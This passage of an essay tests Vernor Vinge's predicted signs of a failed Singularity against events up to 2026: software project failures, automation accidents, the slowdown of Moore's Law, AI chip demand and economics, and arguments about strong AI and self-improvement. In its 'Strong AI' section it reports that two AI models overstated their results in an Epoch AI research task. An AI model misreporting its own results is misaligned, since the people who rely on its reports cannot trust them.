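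Later failures have cost as much or more. In 2011 the British government announced that it was dismantling its National Programme for IT in the health service, a roughly £10 billion project that had tried to impose centrally chosen record systems on hospitals. In 2016 Canada introduced Phoenix, a payroll system for its civil servants. To stay within budget, its managers had removed functions and cancelled a pilot. Phoenix then paid tens of thousands of people too much, too little or nothing, and repairing the damage has cost billions of dollars. Abandoning Phoenix was difficult because the government had already cut the jobs of the payroll staff the software was supposed to replace.

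It is harder to say whether the problem is getting worse, because nobody keeps a complete record of software projects. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier of Oxford examined 1,471 IT projects in 2011 and found an average cost overrun of 27%, but one project in six overran by about 200%. In a 2022 study of more than 5,000 projects, they and their colleagues found that overruns follow a power law, so extreme cases are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Robert Charette wrote about software failure for IEEE Spectrum in 2005 and again in November 2025, when he concluded that success rates had not markedly improved in twenty years, while worldwide spending on IT had more than tripled after inflation.

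That sounds like more of the same, and the power law explains why it can feel like decline. If the chance of an overrun larger than x is proportional to x^(−α), the largest overrun among n projects grows roughly as n^(1/α). If α were 1.5, an invented value, tripling the number of projects would make the largest overrun about twice as large, even if managers were as competent as before. Vinge expected failures to become "more and more spectacular", and in monetary terms they probably have.

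These also may not be the projects Vinge had in mind. His sign concerned attempts to exploit increasing hardware power. Case-file and payroll systems need very little of it, and those projects failed because of bad specifications, haste and poor management. The FBI eventually got its electronic case system, Sentinel, in 2012, after taking the work back from its contractor and finishing it with a smaller team. The most ambitious attempts to use growing hardware power have been the training runs of large AI models, and those have mostly worked.

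### Total automation

Air traffic control, Vinge's example of the failure of total automation, is still not fully automatic, so the collision he imagined has had little chance to happen. The closest thing to a test in British airspace came on 28 August 2023, when an airline filed a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris.

The plan listed a waypoint with the code DVL, for Deauville in northern France, but the route also passed through Devils Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. Software at NATS, the British air traffic control company, had to find the part of the route that crossed British airspace. When it searched for the exit point, it found the wrong DVL, which put the exit thousands of kilometres before the entry. The program could not resolve this, and its developers had designed it to stop rather than pass possibly false data to controllers. The backup took over, processed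 the same plan, and stopped as well, all within about twenty seconds.

Controllers could still see and direct the aircraft in the air, and the system held several hours of flight data. But NATS had lost the automatic handling of new flight plans, so staff had to enter them by hand. This was far too slow for bank holiday traffic, so NATS limited the number of flights. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers, but no aircraft collided.

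The outage had the cause Vinge described but not the result. Both machines ran the same code, so both made the same mistake, and such a backup does not protect against a programming error. But the system stopped safely, and people were there to carry on the work.

Automation has not always failed safely. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. It did so on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died. Every aircraft of the type had the same function, and authorities around the world grounded the fleet. These crashes are much closer to what Vinge feared than the British outage was, although MCAS was one function in an aircraft that people flew.

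Driverless cars are a better test of automation without an operator at the controls, and their record in 2026 is mostly good. Fortune reported in November that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance.

On 11 November, however, California barred the cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix, according to Carscoops.

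Several cars making the same mistake at the same closure resembles Vinge's dozen aircraft on a smaller scale. When a whole fleet shares its software, many cars can fail on the same day even if the fleet's average record is excellent. So far Waymo has dealt with its failures by restricting where the cars may drive. On 18 November the cars were still operating on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week.

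## What has happened to the signs about hardware, research and AI

### Moore's Law after 2007

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, had risen for decades, but that part of the hardware trend had already stopped when Vinge gave his talk in 2007. Intel's fastest chip of November 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, only about a quarter faster than its fastest of two years earlier. Its fastest desktop chip of 2024 peaked at 6.2 gigahertz, while doubling every two years from 2004 would have given nearly 3,900.

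The cause was heat. A switching transistor uses power of roughly

P = C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it has to move per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Until the mid-2000s, engineers who shrank a transistor to 0.7 of its length and width could also cut C and V to 0.7 and raise f by a factor of 1/0.7. Power then fell to 0.49 of its old value, and so did the area, so each square millimetre of chip stayed equally hot. But transistors that work at lower voltages also leak more current when they are off, and the leakage grows roughly tenfold with each further tenth of a volt. Engineers therefore had to stop cutting the voltage. With V fixed, the same shrink leaves each transistor's power unchanged on half the area, which doubles the heat.

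Manufacturers put several processors, called cores, on each chip instead. A reader commenting on *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a blog post by the economist John Quiggin (John Q, 2005), warned that this would make software much harder to write. If a program can split only 90% of its work among cores, it can run at most ten times as fast, however many cores it uses. This came close to Vinge's scenario, because hardware was improving in a way that most programs could not use. Neural networks were an exception, because training them consists mainly of multiplications that a chip can do at the same time.

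Transistor counts kept rising. Intel's 8008 processor of 1972 had 3,500 transistors and Apple's M1 Ultra of 2022 had 114 billion. That is 25 doublings in 50 years, the rate Moore's Law predicts, although the M1 Ultra is two chips joined in one package. But shrinking transistors had become slower and more expensive. Intel took about five years to get from its 14-nanometre process to its 10-nanometre one, when two years had been normal. The newest machines for printing chip patterns cost more than $350 million each. According to figures Milind Shah of Google presented in 2023, the cost of a transistor had stopped falling about a decade earlier. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore*, also writes that chipmakers ran into silicon's physical limits in the last decade or so.

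These causes are physical and economic. Vinge expected manufacturers to slow down for lack of customers, with no physical barrier in sight. Prices help distinguish the two situations, since weak demand lowers them and leaves factories idle. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, plans to charge 10% more in 2027, even for older types, according to *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026). Its 2-nanometre process was in full production by July 2026, and *TSMC's 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026) reported that demand for it might soon exceed demand for the previous generation. Apple may move to the 1.4-nanometre process early because AI chips are taking up so much of the supply, according to *Apple Being Forced To Drop 2nm Process After Just Two Generations* (Sohail, 2026).

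The chipmaker GlobalFoundries did back off much as Vinge described. In 2018 it stopped developing its 7-nanometre process because too few of its customers would pay for it. But they were deterred by the cost of the chips, not by a lack of uses for them, and the company's larger rivals carried on.

### Demand for chips

In the early 2010s, weak demand for hardware seemed quite possible. Worldwide sales of personal computers fell every year from 2012 to 2018, partly because people found their old machines good enough. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling dismissed the Singularity in a short essay for the website Edge (2013): "All the symptoms are absent." He wrote that hardware was not accelerating out of control and that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. He also argued that a Singularity had "no business model" and that Google was too commercial to finance one.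 He thought people were getting the glut of unabsorbed technical riches that Vinge had predicted in 1993 for a world without superhuman minds.

That was a fair description of most of the industry in January 2013, but the image-recognition network from Toronto was already a few months old. Google hired the network's three makers in March and a year later bought DeepMind, a company founded to build general intelligence. The Toronto researchers had trained their network on two Nvidia graphics cards designed for video games. Gamers had paid for the development of the chips that AI needed, whereas Vinge had expected superb entertainment to be what people got if the Singularity failed.

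Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, Xinhua reported, and about 93% of it came from data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. For 2026, Fortune reported plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, or up to $740 billion in total. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who expected demand to exceed the company's capacity in both 2026 and 2027, though he has an interest in saying so because Amazon sells computing.

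Investment on this scale shows what companies expect customers to want, and they may be wrong. In October and November 2026 the PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value, according to 24/7 Wall St. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, although the company says it is growing rapidly. The price of a token, the small unit of text by which AI companies usually bill, had also dropped sharply. Phillips (2026) wrote in October, in *The AI boom has a new complication*, that this drop raised questions about the supposedly unlimited demand for computing.

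### Quiggin's elasticity argument

Whether cheap computation is good or bad for the people who sell it depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the quantity bought responds to price. Quiggin had made this argument in 2005, and in late November 2026 Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, applied it to the AI boom. With P for the price and ε for the elasticity, the quantity bought varies as P^(−ε), and so

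spending ∝ P × P^(−ε) = P^(1−ε)

If the price halves, spending falls to 0.71 of its old level when the elasticity is 0.5, stays the same when it is 1, and rises to 1.41 when it is 1.5. After ten halvings, spending is 3% of its original level in the first case and 32 times that level in the last. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because computing keeps a steady share of the economy only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, as he thinks it has for decades.

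He wrote that if superintelligent agents are built, AI will grow fast enough to take over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave many others largely unchanged. Society would still benefit, but most of the money invested in data centres would be lost. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible", but admitted that nobody can be sure.

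His evidence was a chart from Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, which showed spending on tokens levelling off at OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. Kedrosky wrote that the elasticity was falling towards zero. But if spending is flat while prices fall, the elasticity is 1. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) gives OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity as 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November. In the latest four weeks, customers used 39% more tokens for the same money, so the average price must have fallen by about 28%. With an elasticity of zero, they would have used the same number of tokens and spent 28% less.

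The fall in elasticity from 5.5 to 1.2 is still bad news for anyone who has borrowed money to build a data centre. At 1.2, halving the price raises spending by only 15%. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* also puts the short-run elasticity just above 1. OpenRouter's early figures probably overstated the effect of price, because the models were improving too, and customers would have bought some of the extra tokens without any price cut.

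However, OpenRouter's figures leave out subscriptions and direct sales by AI companies. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and that rents for AI chips at specialist cloud companies rose 48% over the past year. The rise in rents bears most directly on Vinge's sign, which concerned hardware. Better algorithms can make tokens cheaper by using less computation, even while the chips that produce them become more expensive.

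### Would a bust count?

If the data-centre boom collapsed in 2027, chip sales would drop. That is part of what Vinge described, but sales have dropped before as part of an investment cycle. *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?* (Quiggin, 2026) compares data centres with the fibre-optic networks of the dotcom era, which investors also built for demand that did not yet exist. When that boom ended in 2001, worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in a year. Intel still introduced a new generation of smaller transistors about every two years, and sales recovered.

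A bust would count as Vinge's sign only if manufacturers postponed new generations of chips for years because buyers had no use for them. So far manufacturers have kept to their schedule. In November 2026, Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres. Only the worry about returns has much to do with whether anyone can exploit the hardware.

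Quiggin's less hopeful scenario overlaps with Vinge's. If AI transforms coding and mathematics but little else, customers outside those fields will have found no good use for more computing. But an elasticity below 1 could also reduce spending on chips if programs became so efficient that people got everything they wanted from fewer machines. The sales figures would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require checking whether the new software did the jobs people bought it for.

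### Research and materials

Improving chips has become much harder. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. It doubled roughly every decade over about 43 years. This resembles Vinge's 1993 fear that each generation of hardware would be harder to design than the last. But the industry could afford the extra researchers because its sales kept growing, and it would be in trouble if that growth stopped.

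Newer work disputes the wider claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Teresa Fort and colleagues followed the patents of US firms over 46 years and found in 2025 that researchers had become more productive at patenting, while growth unrelated to patents had declined. Patents are a rough measure of ideas, though, and the finding does not overturn the estimate for chips.

The materials research that chips depend on has continued. A few weeks before Vinge's talk, Intel announced transistors with a hafnium-based insulator, which reduced leakage. The industry later raised the transistor's channel into a fin and then, at 2 nanometres, wrapped the gate all the way around it. Faster hardware is also speeding up research, the opposite of Vinge's loop, in which slower hardware holds research back. To print patterns smaller than the wavelength of the light they use, engineers must calculate how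 the light will bend, then distort the mask to compensate. TSMC now does some of this work on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia says that 350 of its systems can replace 40,000 conventional ones.

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam gives a reason to expect less from computers in materials science. Computing power per dollar has risen trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, but designing materials is still hard. Nobody can solve the exact quantum equations for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximations he describes take four times as much computation when the number of atoms doubles. Neural networks trained on the results of slow quantum calculations have since eased this problem. Many need only about twice as much computation for twice as many atoms, but the networks can still be wrong about materials unlike those in their training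 data.

Useful new materials have been slower to appear. Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted 2.2 million crystal structures in 2023 and rated about 380,000 of them stable. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the results and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. In January 2025 a Microsoft team described MatterGen, which proposes materials with a requested property. The team asked for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and a laboratory in Shenzhen made one of the proposed materials and measured 169. In May 2025 MIT disowned a widely reported study that claimed AI had helped scientists at a company discover 44% more materials, and said it had no confidence in the data.

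### Storage and the great databases

Vinge expected data storage and other simple, regular hardware to stall last, but disk drives have improved more slowly than processors. Hitachi announced the first one-terabyte drive in January 2007, and Seagate was shipping samples of a 36-terabyte drive in January 2025, so capacity doubled about every three and a half years. The transistor count of Nvidia's largest chip doubled about every two years, from 681 million in late 2006 to 208 billion in 2024, partly because the 2024 product joins two chips. The memory cells inside processors are about as regular as hardware gets, yet they did not shrink between TSMC's 5-nanometre process and the main version of its 3-nanometre process. Regularity makes a chip easier to design, which matters if complexity is the obstacle, but it helps much less with physical limits.

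He also expected people to own very large databases but have no software to exploit them properly. Two of the most useful collections date from 2007, the year of his talk. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures that grew to 14 million, and the Toronto network learned from 1.2 million of them. The non-profit Common Crawl, founded the same year, copies web pages and gives the archive away.

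Nobody had labelled the web pages, but a language model does not need labels. In training, it reads a passage up to some word and assigns a probability p to the word that actually comes next. Its error is

L = −log p

and training adjusts the weights to make this smaller. Every word in the archive is therefore an exercise with the answer attached. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, about 60% of the text it used came from a filtered version of Common Crawl.

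Vinge thought biology databases would fill faster than anyone could analyse them. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, and by 2022 it had predicted more than 200 million others. Biologists still don't know what many of those proteins do, so Vinge was partly right. With text, the worry is now that there will be too little data. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that AI companies would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032.

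### Strong AI

Vinge (2010) told a conference of AI researchers in July 2010 that hardware was still on track with Hans Moravec's projections. He expected the next few years of work on driverless cars and machine translation to be "profoundly interesting", and thought the researchers would eventually achieve everything that AI optimists had hoped for. He added that if they failed, the remaining problems would be "revelations in themselves".

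By late 2026, few of the obvious candidates for such problems remained. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this statement about the distribution of prime numbers since 1859. In the same month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that come without instructions. In March, people could solve every puzzle, but the best models scored under 1%. Astra got its full score on a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and it scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

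Inventing better ways to train AI has proved harder. In October 2026 Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

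Vinge's Singularity requires AI that surpasses humans at everything, and the Epoch AI result shows that these models did not yet do so, however good they were at mathematics. It is harder to decide whether they counted as strong AI, because they did some things better than any person and others worse than a competent researcher. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed, saying that AI could not yet learn while in use or make itself smarter.

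Naam, a science fiction writer like Vinge, argues that making itself smarter would not get an AI very far. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, or 41% better. The next would be 19% better, and the gains would keep shrinking:

2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2

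Naam assumes, by analogy with molecular simulation, that the difficulty of building an AI grows with the square of its intelligence. All the later generations together would then only double the first AI's intelligence. If difficulty grows with intelligence to the power a, the total gain is a factor of 2^(1/(a−1)), which is 2 when a is 2 but 1,024 when a is 1.1. Nobody has measured the exponent, and Naam accepts that an explosion is possible if it is very close to 1. The calculation also assumes that each generation works with the same computers and data, while AI companies keep adding more.

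His other main argument has aged badly. He thought little work on strong AI was happening because companies had no incentive to build it. By strong AI, he meant a sentient machine with a will of its own. He did foresee great demand for an AI secretary that could follow complex instructions, but companies trying to build one have ended up with systems that prove theorems, and Vinge's definition requires only that a machine surpass people, by whatever means.

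Naam gives no date, only "not anytime soon". Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, says that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away, while experts in Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, think it may come as soon as 2027. The period Vinge predicted runs until the end of 2030.

### General assemblers

Nobody has built a nanotechnological general assembler. Quiggin joked in *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005) that the products of such nanotechnology were about as visible to the naked eye as their subatomic components, and this was still true in October 2026. Chemists have made molecular motors, and in 2017 a group at Manchester built a molecule with a programmable arm that could produce one of several compounds. Each of these devices does only one narrow kind of job.

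AI has made more difference to protein design. In 1981 Eric Drexler, who later popularised the idea of assemblers, proposed designing new proteins as the first step towards them. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that do not exist in nature, and his laboratory now relies heavily on neural networks to do this. A machine that builds arbitrary objects is still a long way off, and few laboratories are trying to build one. Vinge expected assemblers to depend on something like strong AI, so they would probably not exist in 2026 even if the Singularity were only a few years away.
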